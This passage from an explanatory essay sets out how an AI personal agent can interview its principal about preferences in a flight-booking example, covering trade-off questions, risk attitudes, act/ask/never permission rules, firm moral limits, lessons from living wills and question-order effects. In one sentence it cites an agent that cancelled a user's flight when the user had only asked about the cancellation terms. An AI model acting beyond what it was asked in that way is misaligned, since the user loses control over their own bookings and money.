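This decision doesn't need the second swap. After the first, the principal is choosing between $450 for 18 hours and $575 for 10, so the interviewer can ask whether saving eight hours is worth $125. Most people can answer that without working out the maximum they would pay.

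The even swaps method suits a single important purchase with a few options. With twenty flights and six objectives, the principal would have to answer dozens of questions, and a careless early answer would carry through to the final choice. Asking people to match amounts can also give different results from asking them to choose between options, because of the prominence effect. People refuse to trade some things at all, such as a child's safety, and the agent should record those as limits instead of pressing for a trade-off.

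### When the scores don't simply add up

An additive model assumes that an improvement on one objective is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, call overlooking this assumption "a serious trap for the unwary analyst". According to Pöyhönen, the assumption often fails, and analysts usually don't check it.

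It fails in the flight example. In the model, a refund is worth $125 on any ticket. But if there is a one-in-five chance that the trip will be cancelled, a full refund is worth $80 on average on a $400 ticket and $180 on a $900 one. Objectives can also interact for reasons unrelated to money. A principal might pay a lot for a shorter journey if they land just before a meeting, but very little if they land the night before.

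An agent can look for interactions by asking about the same trade under different conditions: "You'd pay $60 to save an hour. Would you still pay that if you had the next day free?" If the answer changes, the agent can either use separate weights for separate kinds of trip or replace the interacting objectives with what the principal cares about. For example, price and refundability can be combined into expected cost. With a one-in-five chance of canceling, B costs 0.8 × $700 = $560 on average and A still costs $450, so B's eight-hour saving costs $110 instead of $250.

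A small chance of losing $450 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $450 multiplied by that chance. Whether the principal considers the two equally bad depends on their attitude to risk.

### Attitudes to risk

Economists often measure a person's attitude to risk with a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that the person likes exactly as much as a gamble. Someone whose certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average payout is risk-averse.

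A choice list can be used to estimate a person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value as much as a gamble. In an example from *Context matters* (Zhou and Hey, 2017), each row offers a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with a 70% chance of £15 and otherwise nothing. The sure amount rises from £1.50 in the first row to £15 in the last. If a person chooses the gamble in every row up to £4.50 and the sure amount from £6 onwards, their certainty equivalent is between £4.50 and £6, well below the gamble's average payoff of £10.50.

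A travel agent could measure attitude to risk by asking about refundable tickets: "There's a one-in-five chance you won't go. The nonrefundable ticket is $450. Would you take a refundable one at $500? At $550? At $600?" A principal who cared only about the average cost would pay up to $562.50 for the refundable ticket, because 0.8 × $562.50 = $450. One who would pay $600 accepts a higher average cost to avoid paying for a trip they never take.

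It would be convenient if the agent could ask a few questions like this and then use one risk score everywhere. Zhou and Hey's results suggest that it can't. They gave 96 people four kinds of task:

- 48 choice lists;
- 80 separate choices between two lotteries;
- 54 tasks that revealed the certainty equivalent of a lottery through a slider;
- 81 tasks in which people divided tokens between possible outcomes.

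For each person and each kind of task, the researchers estimated *r*, the degree of risk aversion in a standard formula for the value of money, u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r). An *r* of zero means the person cares only about the average payoff, and higher numbers mean more caution. The researchers left out 20 people for whom at least one estimate failed.

The four tasks gave inconsistent measures of how cautious each person was, so risk aversion may not be a stable trait, or some of the tasks may measure it poorly. Correlations between methods ranged from 0.04 to 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The lowest was between choice lists and separate choices, although both ask people to pick one of two lotteries. The median risk-aversion coefficient, *r*, was 0.17 with the lists and 1.05 with the token tasks. At those values, an even chance of £5 or £15 is worth the same as a certain £9.77 and £8.59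 respectively. The choice of task affected the estimates more than the choice of economic model did.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since people can get tired or careless over 263 tasks with modest prizes. That explanation wouldn't help an agent much, because its interview will be far shorter and noisier. Zhou and Hey also report that earlier comparisons repeatedly found little correlation between methods.

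Investment firms face the same problem when they use suitability questionnaires to decide how much risk a customer should take. A typical one asks how the customer would react if their savings fell by a fifth. Zhou and Hey didn't test such questionnaires, but if answers about one lottery predict choices about another so poorly, there is good reason to doubt that a calm answer on a form predicts a calm reaction to a falling market. These forms also tend to combine willingness to take risks with the ability to absorb a loss, which doesn't depend on attitude. A student who couldn't replace a lost $450 ticket needs the refund however adventurous they feel.

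A personal agent therefore shouldn't use a bank's "cautious investor" label to choose fares. It should ask about the risk in the decision at hand, giving the actual amounts and the best available estimate of the chances.

### What patients thought of five methods

An accurate method is little use if the principal gives up halfway through. In *Assessing patient preferences for medical decision making*, Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann (2025) had 123 people in Germany, just over half of them chronically ill, try five methods online. The participants imagined having a severe, progressive disease and choosing between three treatments that differed in effectiveness, side effects and how the patient takes them.

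Two of the methods were simple. In direct weighting, people divided 100 points among those three features. In best-worst scaling, they picked the most and the least important feature from a small set.

Two of the methods came from health economics. In the time trade-off, people chose between ten years on a treatment and fewer years in full health. In the standard gamble, they said what risk of immediate death they would accept for a chance of full health.

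The fifth was PAPRIKA, short for Potentially All Pairwise Rankings of all Possible Alternatives. People saw pairs of treatments that differed in exactly two ways, such as a more effective monthly infusion and a less effective daily pill. They chose one or said they liked both equally.

Participants then rated statements about each method from 1 (don't agree at all) to 5 (fully agree):

| Method | "I was able to express which type of treatment I prefer" | "I find this method too complex" | "Overall, I am satisfied" |
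|---|---|---|---|
| PAPRIKA | 4.0 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Standard gamble | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Time trade-off | 3.5 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Direct weighting | 3.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Best-worst scaling | 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The easiest methods were the least popular, apparently because people felt they couldn't say enough with them. Three participants said the gamble and the time trade-off were too theoretical or distressing. Two found PAPRIKA useful but hard work, because they had to read each pair closely to spot the differences.

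These ratings measure which methods people liked, but Fusiak and colleagues didn't test which method described people's preferences most accurately. Nearly everyone in the sample was well educated and used a computer or smartphone daily. The analysis also leaves out the 135 people who started the questionnaire but didn't finish, some of whom may have quit because they found the methods tiresome.

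### Ten minutes, out loud

A handful of PAPRIKA-style questions that include prices is probably best for a short spoken interview. Trade-off questions are the least prone to range errors, and the patients liked this form best. The patients read the pairs of options on a screen, so a spoken version has to be simpler. The agent should mention only the two ways the options differ and say that everything else is the same.

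This form also spares the principal from producing numbers. Morton and Fasolo describe research in which people who were less comfortable with numbers found it easier to score options in words. But the words are hard for an agent to interpret. Pöyhönen compared two scales, and "strongly more important" meant 5 times as important on one and 2.33 times on the other. People used the phrase about equally often on both, in 22% and 18% of their answers. An answer such as "I'd take the shorter one" has a much clearer meaning.

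The agent can spend the first two minutes grouping the objectives and describing the worst flight in the range. It then asks what the principal would fix first, and what next. The agent needs only this order to decide which trade-offs to ask about.

The agent spends the next five minutes asking the person to choose between options. "Two flights are the same except that one is $150 cheaper and the other is three hours shorter. Which would you take?" Our principal takes the shorter flight, so an hour is worth at least $50 to them. When the price difference is $240, they take the cheaper flight, so an hour is worth less than $80. They also take the cheaper flight at $195, which narrows the range to between $50 and $65. The agent should sometimes start with a high price difference and sometimes with a low one, so that the first figure doesn't always bias the answer in the same direction.

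The remaining three minutes are enough to ask about the refund, stating the chance of canceling, and to ask whether the principal's answers would change for a different kind of trip. The principal never has to name an exact value for an hour, because even at $50 an hour, the eight hours that Flight B saves are worth $400, and B costs only $250 more.

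## Setting what the agent may do, must not do and must ask about

The principal would pay at least $50 to save an hour, so Flight B is the better choice, but that doesn't settle whether the agent may spend $700 on it without checking first. The interview therefore has to sort the agent's likely actions into those it may take by itself, those it must ask about first, and those it must never take.

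### Act, ask first, never

Whether an agent should be allowed to take an action, forbidden to take it or required to ask first depends mostly on how much the principal could lose, how much of the loss the agent could undo, and how often the action comes up.

A rough calculation combines the first two. Asking is worthwhile when p × L > c, where *p* is the chance that the principal would object, *L* is what they would lose after the agent had undone what it could, and *c* is the cost of interrupting them. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the principal would object to Flight A, and the interruption costs $5. Flight A's $450 fare is nonrefundable, so the expected loss is $45 and the agent should ask. If the airline allowed free cancellation for a day, a mistake might cause the principal only $10 worth of trouble. The expected loss would then be $1, and the agent could book the flight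 and report it immediately.

Small mistakes add up when a choice recurs. Suppose the wrong seat on a flight costs the principal $2 worth of comfort, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of choosing it, and interrupting the principal to ask costs $5. For one flight, the expected loss is $0.20, so the question isn't worth asking. Over 40 flights a year, the expected loss is 40 × 0.1 × $2 = $8, which is more than the cost of asking once. The agent should ask about seats once, in the interview, and follow the answer.

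The weak point in this calculation is *p*, because the agent has to estimate it. An agent that has misread a request will be confident that the principal won't object. The Instinct user whose flight was canceled had only asked about the cancellation terms. Expensive or irreversible actions therefore need fixed rules that apply however confident the agent is. For our principal, the rules might look like this:

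| | Act | Ask first | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a flight | Up to $300, including fees | $300 to $900 | Over $900 |
| Nonrefundable fares | Up to $100 | Over $100 | Any fare, if the date of the trip isn't confirmed |
| Personal data | Give the airline the details it needs to issue a ticket | Give a passport number to a travel website | Share health information or bank logins |
| Existing bookings | Check in, choose a free seat | Change or cancel a flight | |

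When two rows conflict, the stricter one applies. A nonrefundable fare of $250 is within the spending allowance, but the agent still has to ask. It also has to ask about Flight A and Flight B.

A "never" rule is stricter than an "ask first" rule because the agent doesn't propose the action at all. This spares the principal some pointless questions and keeps them from approving the action in a hurry. They can still change the rule, but must do so deliberately.

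The rules on personal data are strict because an agent can't take back information once it has shared it. Skatova, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *Unpacking privacy*, asked people in several ways how much they valued keeping different kinds of data private. People typically rated financial and medical data as most important to protect, and data from supermarket loyalty cards, electricity meters and activity trackers as least important. Most people ranked the kinds of data consistently whichever way the researchers asked. A ban on sharing financial and medical data is therefore a sensible starting point, which each principal can adjust.

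### When people say "never"

Some limits are practical, such as a $900 budget that a principal would raise to $1,000 after a pay rise. Other limits are moral, and people say they would keep them whatever they could gain by breaking them. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, call the values behind these moral limits protected values, meaning that they resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones. They propose that protected values come from rules about actions, so people care about their own participation as well as the results. For example, people with a protected value for forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if their purchase would make no difference. A principal might likewise forbid an agent to lie to a hotel on their behalf, even if the lie would harm nobody.

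Asking about such a value can itself cause offense. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set something sacred against money, from tragic ones, which set two sacred things against each other. They had 228 people read about a hospital director who could pay $1,000,000 for a five-year-old's liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. The researchers combined readers' answers into an outrage score from 1 to 7. The score averaged 1.5 when the director quickly chose to save the boy, but 3.4 when he saved him after long thought. In another version, where the director had one liver and two sick children, the average was 4.4 when he chose quickly and 3.2 when he thought for a long time.

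These readers were judging someone else's decision, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to an agent's questions. Still, an agent could insult the principal just by asking, "Would you let me share your daughter's school schedule for a $200 discount?"

The agent can't rely on a standard list of taboos. When Tetlock and colleagues asked political activists about buying and selling things like votes and human organs, liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded.

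### Some absolutes give way

People don't always stick to an absolute rule once they consider a concrete case. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, read 50 students a list of 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes sewn by young children. On average, students said that 57% of the actions were unacceptable however great the benefits. When the interviewer asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each of these actions, they could do so for about half. But they changed only about 10% of their "never" answers.

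A later online experiment with 63 people included a group who tried to imagine such benefits for half of the items. "Never" answers fell from 48% to 34% on those items but barely changed on the others (46% and 47%). Thinking about one limit apparently didn't lead people to reconsider the rest, so an agent would have to ask about each limit separately.

People also relaxed their absolute limits when the risk was small. In another of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 49 people decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause harm, such as fatal allergic reactions or the extinction of a wild plant. Some said that a given harm was unacceptable at any level, but they still approved the wheat in 43% of those cases if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. They approved it in only 8% if the chance was one in ten.

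Baron and Leshner's conclusion that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held" seems too sweeping. People kept most of their "never" answers when challenged, and asking them to imagine an exception suggests that the researcher expects one. People may also treat a risk of one in ten million as no risk. Bet On It's *Tetlock and Taboo* describes research in which 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoptions. When the researchers changed the proposal to meet the usual objections, for example by guaranteeing everyone a high minimum income, 60% still opposed it. In *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects*, people with strong protected values gave the same answers however the researchers described the outcomes, while people with few such values were easily swayed. A firmly held limit may therefore be one of the more reliable things a principal tells an agent.

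The wheat experiment does show why an agent shouldn't take every "never" literally. Suppose a principal says, "Never let me miss my daughter's recital." If the agent treated missing it as infinitely bad, any risk of missing it would be infinitely bad too, because even a tiny probability times infinity is infinite. Every flight has some chance of a long delay, so the agent could never book one. The agent should turn the wish into a rule about its own actions, such as "Don't book a flight that lands less than six hours before the recital", and ask the principal to approve the six hours.

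### Testing a limit without pressing

Baron and Leshner suggest repeatedly challenging protected values, as a kind of "cognitive therapy". They were mainly concerned with public policy, where one citizen's infinite value for a forest would outweigh everyone else's preferences. A personal agent doesn't have that problem because it acts for one person. The principal misses some good options if a limit is too strict, but the harm may be permanent if the agent talks them out of a limit they needed.

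Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. An agent that keeps rephrasing its question could therefore get a yes that reflects only the wording.

The safer approach is to ask what a limit covers and never what it would take to buy an exception. Suppose the principal says, "Don't tell anyone about my health." The agent could then:

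1. Repeat the limit in the principal's words and confirm that it already applies.
2. Describe one realistic case in which following it might hurt the principal: "You're allergic to nuts. Should I tell the airline, or keep that private too?"
3. Make it clear that "no exceptions" is a perfectly good answer.
4. Record only the exception the principal agrees to. If they aren't sure, keep the original limit.
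5. Drop the subject unless the principal brings it up or a real conflict arises.

In the example, one of the principal's health concerns conflicts with another, and no money is involved. When Baron and Leshner asked people for exceptions, most of the ones people thought of were similar, such as sacrificing one species to save several others.

### Using edge cases to make a rule precise

Many limits are too vague for an agent to follow. The table's rule on nonrefundable fares might have started as "Don't lock me into anything." To find out what the principal means, the agent can invent cases that the sentence doesn't settle and change one detail at a time:

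| Invented case | The principal's answer |
|---|---|
| An $80 nonrefundable fare for a trip with a confirmed date | "Just book it." |
| The same trip for $450 | "Ask me." |
| The $80 fare, but the date isn't confirmed | "No. Wait until it is." |
| The $450 fare, which the airline would refund as credit | "That's still locked in. Ask me." |

The first two cases differ only in price, so the cutoff lies somewhere between $80 and $450. The agent asks for a figure, and the principal says $100. The first and third cases differ only in whether the date is confirmed, so that matters too. The fourth shows that the principal doesn't count airline credit as a refund.

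The agent can now write a conditional rule: "If the date is confirmed, book nonrefundable fares up to $100 and ask about anything higher. If it isn't confirmed, don't book them. Treat airline credit as nonrefundable." It should read the rule back to the principal, who may have had a reason the agent didn't guess. For example, if they rejected the third case because that client often cancels, the rule is too broad.

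No set of cases covers every situation. A ticket might be refundable except for a $90 fee, and the rule leaves unclear whether that counts as refundable. The agent needs a fallback for such gaps, and the obvious one is to ask.

### What happened with living wills

Doctors and lawyers have spent decades helping people write instructions for situations they haven't faced. A living will states which medical treatments a person would want if they became unable to decide. Fagerlin and Schneider argue in *Enough* (2004) that living wills have failed as public policy. They say the policy can work only if people write living wills, know what they will want, and express it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is making the decision, and that person must understand and follow it.

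Fagerlin and Schneider found problems with living wills at every step. Only about 18% of Americans had one. In one study, 77% of older people changed their minds about a treatment at least once when researchers described it differently. Among 182 hospital patients with living wills, only 16% had the document in their charts.

Living will forms went through three versions. The first were too general to give doctors much guidance. The second asked about specific treatments, but patients had to answer more questions than they could understand. The third recorded a patient's broad values in order to infer the rest, an approach Fagerlin and Schneider dismiss as producing platitudes. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, they usually answered, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

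Vague conditions in living wills caused trouble even when doctors had the document. Many living wills apply only once the patient is dying, and doctors and families rarely decided that a patient was dying until treatment looked pointless anyway. An agent told to ask before doing anything "risky" could similarly fail to ask because it doesn't consider its own plan risky.

Fagerlin and Schneider prefer a durable power of attorney, in which a patient names someone to decide for them. That person will know more when the time comes than the patient could have known in advance. But relatives and other surrogates often guess wrong about what the patient would choose. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarizes a 2006 review of 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates answered the same hypothetical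 questions. The surrogates predicted the patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by the patients did no better than the next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

The surrogates were more accurate about familiar situations. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that they were right 79% of the time about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about dementia. The finding on prior discussion is less settled than it looks, because *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

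Shalowitz and colleagues also tested a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicted that a patient would want lifesaving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterward. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. This suggests that an agent should start from sensible defaults and use the interview to find out where the principal differs from most people. The interview is still necessary because a default will be wrong for everyone who differs from it.

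Fagerlin and Schneider report one result that is more encouraging for written instructions. Living wills didn't help relatives or family doctors predict a patient's wishes, but they did help emergency room doctors who had never met the patient. A new agent is in much the same position as those doctors.

### Wishes that change

Even an accurate record can go out of date. Fagerlin and Schneider cite an analysis of 11 studies in which 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, over periods as short as two years. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) covers 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of those studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Many of these changes seemed to be driven by changes in health, mood and understanding of the illness.

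Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with a rise of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed their views. This is partly because a patient who wavers once and then returns to their original view still counts as having changed.

People's broad aims may not last longer than their specific choices. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, a study of frail older people, at least 80% of participants rated five aims consistently, including comfort and independence, but only 61% rated extending life consistently. Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between goals and specific preferences.

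Supporters of advance planning have responded by changing their expectations. McMahan, Hickman and Sudore (2024), in *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field of Advance Care Planning*, say it has moved beyond forms to lifelong planning. *Reimagining and rebranding advance care planning* concedes that many trials failed to show that planning made care match patients' goals, except among people who were about to die. It proposes the name "advance care preparation" and aims to prepare people to make decisions when they arise. Murali and colleagues also recommend this approach. Fagerlin and Schneider would still consider a living will for a patient with a clear condition, an imminent crisis and strong, specific wishes.

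A flight agent has an easier job than a hospital treating an unconscious patient, because it can usually contact its principal. It can follow standing rules in familiar situations and ask about the rest. It should also ask what to do when a rule doesn't fit. In two large studies that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 71% and 78% of patients preferred to leave final decisions about resuscitation to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated preferences followed. Some principals may similarly want the agent to use its judgment.

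### How often to ask

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports on a survey of more than a thousand people in several regions. About eight in ten preferred AI systems that ask before acting in high-stakes matters such as money, medical care and family logistics, even if that made the systems slower. Respondents also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo, and three-quarters considered automatic refunds for an AI's financial errors very important. The published summary doesn't explain how the researchers chose the participants. People may also feel differently if an agent asks for their approval many times a day.

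Too many requests can make an otherwise capable agent unpleasant to use. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could adapt to how people like to be consulted. They defined 31 settings for things such as how often an agent asks for confirmation, how fast it works and how it handles errors. Each simulated user had one setting and showed it only by how they behaved. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience.

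AI judges gave those scores, which agreed only moderately to fairly well with human ratings. The improvement combines all the settings, so it doesn't show how much came from asking more or less often. The study supports adapting to the person but doesn't identify a best number of confirmations. It also measured how pleasant the interaction was, and a principal who enjoys an agent that asks little may not notice its mistakes. The agent can ask fewer questions about seats when the principal sounds impatient, but it shouldn't loosen a spending limit for that reason.

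The interview should also settle what the agent does if it can't reach the principal, as in the earlier case of the fare that expires at midnight. Suppose the agent expects Flight A's price to rise by $60. If it books and the principal didn't want the ticket, they lose $450. If it waits and they did want the ticket, they lose $60. If *p* is the chance that the principal would object, booking has the lower expected cost only when 450*p* < 60(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below about 12%.

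The agent can leave out the algebra and ask, "If a fare is about to go up by $60 and I can't reach you, should I buy a ticket we can't return?" Our principal says, "Call me once, but not after ten. If I don't pick up, let it go." The agent adds this to the rule on nonrefundable fares and, on the night in question, calls at 9:30.

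## The order of the questions

By this point the agent has questions about objectives, trade-offs, limits and how to consult the principal. The order in which it asks them can change the answers. Psychologists and survey researchers have reported many such order effects, but only some held up when other researchers tested them again, so a designer needs to know which ones to plan around.

### How one reason crowds out another

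Order can matter even within a single question. Query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan introduced in 2007, describes how:

1. People break a decision into smaller questions, such as "Why should I keep this flight?" and "Why should I switch?", usually without noticing.
2. They answer these one at a time, starting with the reasons for the status quo, which is whatever they'll get if they do nothing.
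3. The reasons they recall first make opposing reasons harder to recall.
4. They decide by the balance of the reasons that came to mind.

Weber and Johnson's *Constructing Preferences from Memory* illustrates the third step with someone who has just moved. They have almost remembered their new phone number when a clerk reads out the old one, and then they can't recall the new one. Similar interference probably explains why sample objectives narrowed the lists students wrote.

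Suppose the agent has put a free hold on Flight A and asks whether the principal wants to switch to Flight B. The principal will probably think first about the $250 they're saving, and fewer reasons for switching will then come to mind. If the agent had held Flight B, the principal would probably have thought first about the shorter journey and the refund.

Johnson and his coauthors developed the theory to explain why people value a mug more once they own it. As Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg (2017) recount in *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage*, owners thought first of reasons that raised the mug's value, and potential buyers thought first of reasons that lowered it. When Johnson's team had people list their reasons in the opposite order, the gap between the two groups' prices shrank. Columbia Business School's *Query Theory and Aspect Listing* says that reversing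 the order can eliminate the gap.

### Waiting for a bigger gift certificate

In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice*, also from 2007, Weber, Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on decisions about waiting. They told half the participants that they might receive a $50 Amazon gift certificate that day, but could instead choose a larger one in three months. They told the other half that they might receive a $75 certificate in three months, but could instead choose a smaller one that day. One participant, picked in advance, would really get a certificate, so people had some reason to answer truthfully.

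Both groups compared money now with money later, and only the status quo differed. In the first experiment, 176 people typed their thoughts before choosing. Those who expected the certificate that day were earlier to think of reasons for taking it immediately, and such reasons made up 39% of their thoughts, against 28% in the other group. Those expecting it that day also demanded much more for waiting.

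People might have decided first and then typed thoughts to justify the decision. So in a second experiment, with 112 people, Weber and colleagues had half of them list their reasons in the usual order, starting with the status quo, and half in the opposite order.

The researchers measured patience with a discount factor, δ = (x₁/x₂)^(1/t), where *x₁* is the amount today that a person likes as much as *x₂* after *t* years. A factor of 1 means the person values money later as much as the same amount today. In the usual order, the average was 0.28 for people who expected the certificate that day and 0.63 for those who expected it later. In the opposite order, the averages were 0.41 and 0.48. Three months is a quarter of a year, so a factor of 0.28 makes $100 in three months worth 100 × 0.28^0.25, or about $73, today. The table converts all four averages the same way.

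| Order of reasons | Value of the later $100 to people expecting a certificate today | Value to people expecting one in three months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | $73 | $89 | $16 |
| Opposite | $80 | $83 | $3 |

The $3 gap isn't statistically significant, but with only about 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If only the order people typed their reasons in mattered, the gap should also have reversed. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may have silently gone through the reasons in the usual order anyway.

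A third experiment tested memory more directly. After choosing, people read short sentences and judged as quickly as they could whether each was a reason for a decision like theirs. Those who had expected the certificate that day were faster to recognize reasons for taking it immediately, and the other group was faster to recognize reasons for waiting. This suggests that some reasons may have become harder to recall, although Weber and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty in switching between tasks could also explain the result.

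### Does the theory hold up?

Query theory has done fairly well in later tests. Spälti and colleagues, a separate team, had people read about two candidates for mayor, one of whom was identified as the incumbent. People who listed their reasons freely preferred the incumbent by 0.75 standard deviations. The preference rose to 1.48 when people had to begin with reasons for the incumbent, and fell to 0.49 when they had to begin with reasons for the challenger.

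Those figures leave out 100 people who ignored the instructions, more than a quarter of those who were told to follow a set order. People who comply may differ from people who don't, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 27 papers. Describing a decision differently shifted choices by 0.92 standard deviations when researchers didn't interfere with the order of people's reasons, and by 0.39 when they did. The remaining shift of 0.39 suggests that the order of reasons only partly explains the effect. Two of the paper's four authors, Johnson and Weber, helped develop query theory, so an independent review would be more convincing.

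### A specific question before a general one

The order of people's own thoughts mattered in these experiments, but an interviewer's questions can also put a topic in someone's mind. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1987), in *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys*, asked 180 students how happy they were with life in general and how often they went on dates. When the general question came first, the answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12. When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66, as if students were judging their whole lives by their dating. Average happiness didn't change, so comparing only averages would have missed the effect.

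For another group, the researchers introduced the questions together, as two areas of life they wanted to learn about. The dating question still came first, but the correlation was only 0.15. Strack and colleagues explain this by the rules of conversation. If someone asks "How is your wife?" and then "How is your family?", most people assume the second question is about the rest of the family. Similarly, students who saw the questions as a pair apparently left dating out of their general answer because they had already covered it.

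This result became well known after its publication in 1988, but similar effects have been hard to reproduce. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated well-known psychology experiments in many places. According to Replication Index, a blog critical of the original research, its test of this kind of order effect had more than 7,000 participants and found a small effect in the opposite direction. The blog also cites a meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi (2005), in *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgements*, as evidence that other teams' effects were much weaker and often unreliable. Schimmack writes the blog, so the two sources aren't independent. *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* used surveys that asked people about their lives more than once in the same interview, and found that the questions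 in between had only small effects.

The effect may depend on who is answering. Saeki, Oishi and colleagues (2014) found in *Life Satisfaction Judgments and Item-Order Effects Across Cultures* that Americans gave more weight than Japanese respondents to the best parts of their lives, especially when they were asked about those parts first.

Question order therefore probably has a modest effect at most, and its direction is hard to predict. If an agent spends five minutes asking about layovers and then asks "What matters most to you in a flight?", one principal might say "layovers" because they've just been thinking about them. Another might leave them out because they think the agent already knows, and the agent could then give layovers too little weight for someone who hates them. Asking the general question first avoids both problems and takes no extra effort.

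Earlier questions may also affect answers about money. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* concluded that the order of attitude questions in an online survey may influence what people later say they would pay for climate policies. A price mentioned early can also pull the prices people later give toward it, but the evidence is mixed. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes a study that found this effect very weak for ordinary goods and absent for lotteries.

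### Fatigue and practice

Tired people often settle for an answer that is good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. A tired principal might take the first acceptable option, agree with whatever the agent suggests, or say "I don't mind" when they do.

Krosnick and Alwin varied the order of the options in a 1984 survey and found that people favored those near the top (*An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*). When people hear a list instead of reading it, they may favor the last options because those are the easiest to remember, and this seems to affect older people more. An agent that reads out six seat types over the phone may therefore mistake the effect of its list order for the principal's taste.

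Late questions also have an advantage, because people learn as they go, as they did in Hoeffler and Ariely's microwave study. The hardest questions therefore probably belong in the middle, after some practice but before the principal gets tired. The point at which fatigue begins to outweigh practice varies from person to person, but an agent can watch for signs of fatigue, such as shorter and faster answers, and ask the remaining questions another day.

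### One principal gets only one order

Survey researchers guard against order effects by giving each person a randomly chosen question order and averaging the answers. We can write one person's answer as y = v + b + e, where *v* is what they would say if order had no influence, *b* is the effect of the order they got, and *e* is random error. Suppose an hour is worth $60 to everyone, and one order adds $10 to people's answers while the reverse order subtracts $10. If 500 people get each order, the average answer will be close to $60.

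A personal agent has one principal, who hears the questions in one order. The answer will be about $70 or about $50, and it won't show whether the order raised or lowered it. Repeating the question in the same way reduces only *e*. If preferences form during the interview, there may be no *v* that is independent of the order.

An adaptive interview, in which each answer influences the next question, is harder still. Suppose the principal has just paid a large bill and mentions price first. The agent asks three more questions about price, which remind the principal of more reasons to save money. The agent may then treat the four matching answers as independent evidence, even though they all came from one remark. The interviewer that kept returning to post-apocalyptic fiction is an extreme example of this problem.

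Two people with identical tastes can get completely different interviews if they start with different topics. A company could measure the average effect of the opening question by comparing groups of users who were asked different ones, but it couldn't use that average to correct any one person's record.

Researchers have published little on order effects in interviews run by language models, even in 2025 and 2026. The studies of AI interviewers described earlier compared kinds and amounts of questioning. In a simple experiment, a company could randomly give users one of two orders of the same questions, then test a week later which group's agents better predict its users' new choices. Until someone does this, designers have to rely on experiments with surveys and typed lists of reasons. An AI interviewer that replies could make order effects larger or smaller than in those experiments.

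### Reducing the effect of order

Some precautions take little effort. The agent should ask open questions before it shows any list, as it does for objectives. When it offers options, it should shuffle them each time, and in a spoken interview it should offer only two or three.

For an important choice, the agent can ask for reasons on both sides. The certificate experiment suggests starting with the side the principal would normally consider last. If the agent is holding Flight A, it could say, "Give me one good reason to switch to B," wait for the answer, and then ask for a reason to stay with A. Asking for one reason at a time also makes the request harder to ignore than the written instructions in the mayoral experiment. If neither flight is the status quo, the agent can pick the starting side at random.

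Strong reasons can overcome the advantage of the status quo. In another experiment by Spälti and colleagues, with 713 people, a candidate's political position could outweigh the advantage of being the incumbent.

The agent can also repeat its most important question with the starting point reversed. Halfway through the interview, it asks, "Say you're booked on a 15-hour flight. How much extra would you pay to switch to a 10-hour one?" The principal says $250, or $50 an hour. Near the end, the agent asks, "Say you're booked on the 10-hour flight. How much cheaper would the 15-hour one have to be for you to switch?" The principal says $325, or $65 an hour.

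The agent should record a range of $50 to $65 rather than average the two answers, then check whether the difference affects the booking. Flight B costs $31.25 for each hour it saves, so it is the better choice at either figure. If it cost $60 for each hour saved, the two answers would favor different flights, and the agent should show the principal both and let them decide. Agreement between the answers is only weak evidence that the preference is settled, because the principal may have remembered the first figure and calculated the second from it.

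### A sequence for twenty minutes

No experiment has tested a whole interview of this kind, so the following order is a judgment based on the separate findings. The agent should keep the blocks in this order and adapt the questions within each block.

| Minutes | Subject | Reason for the position |
|---|---|---|
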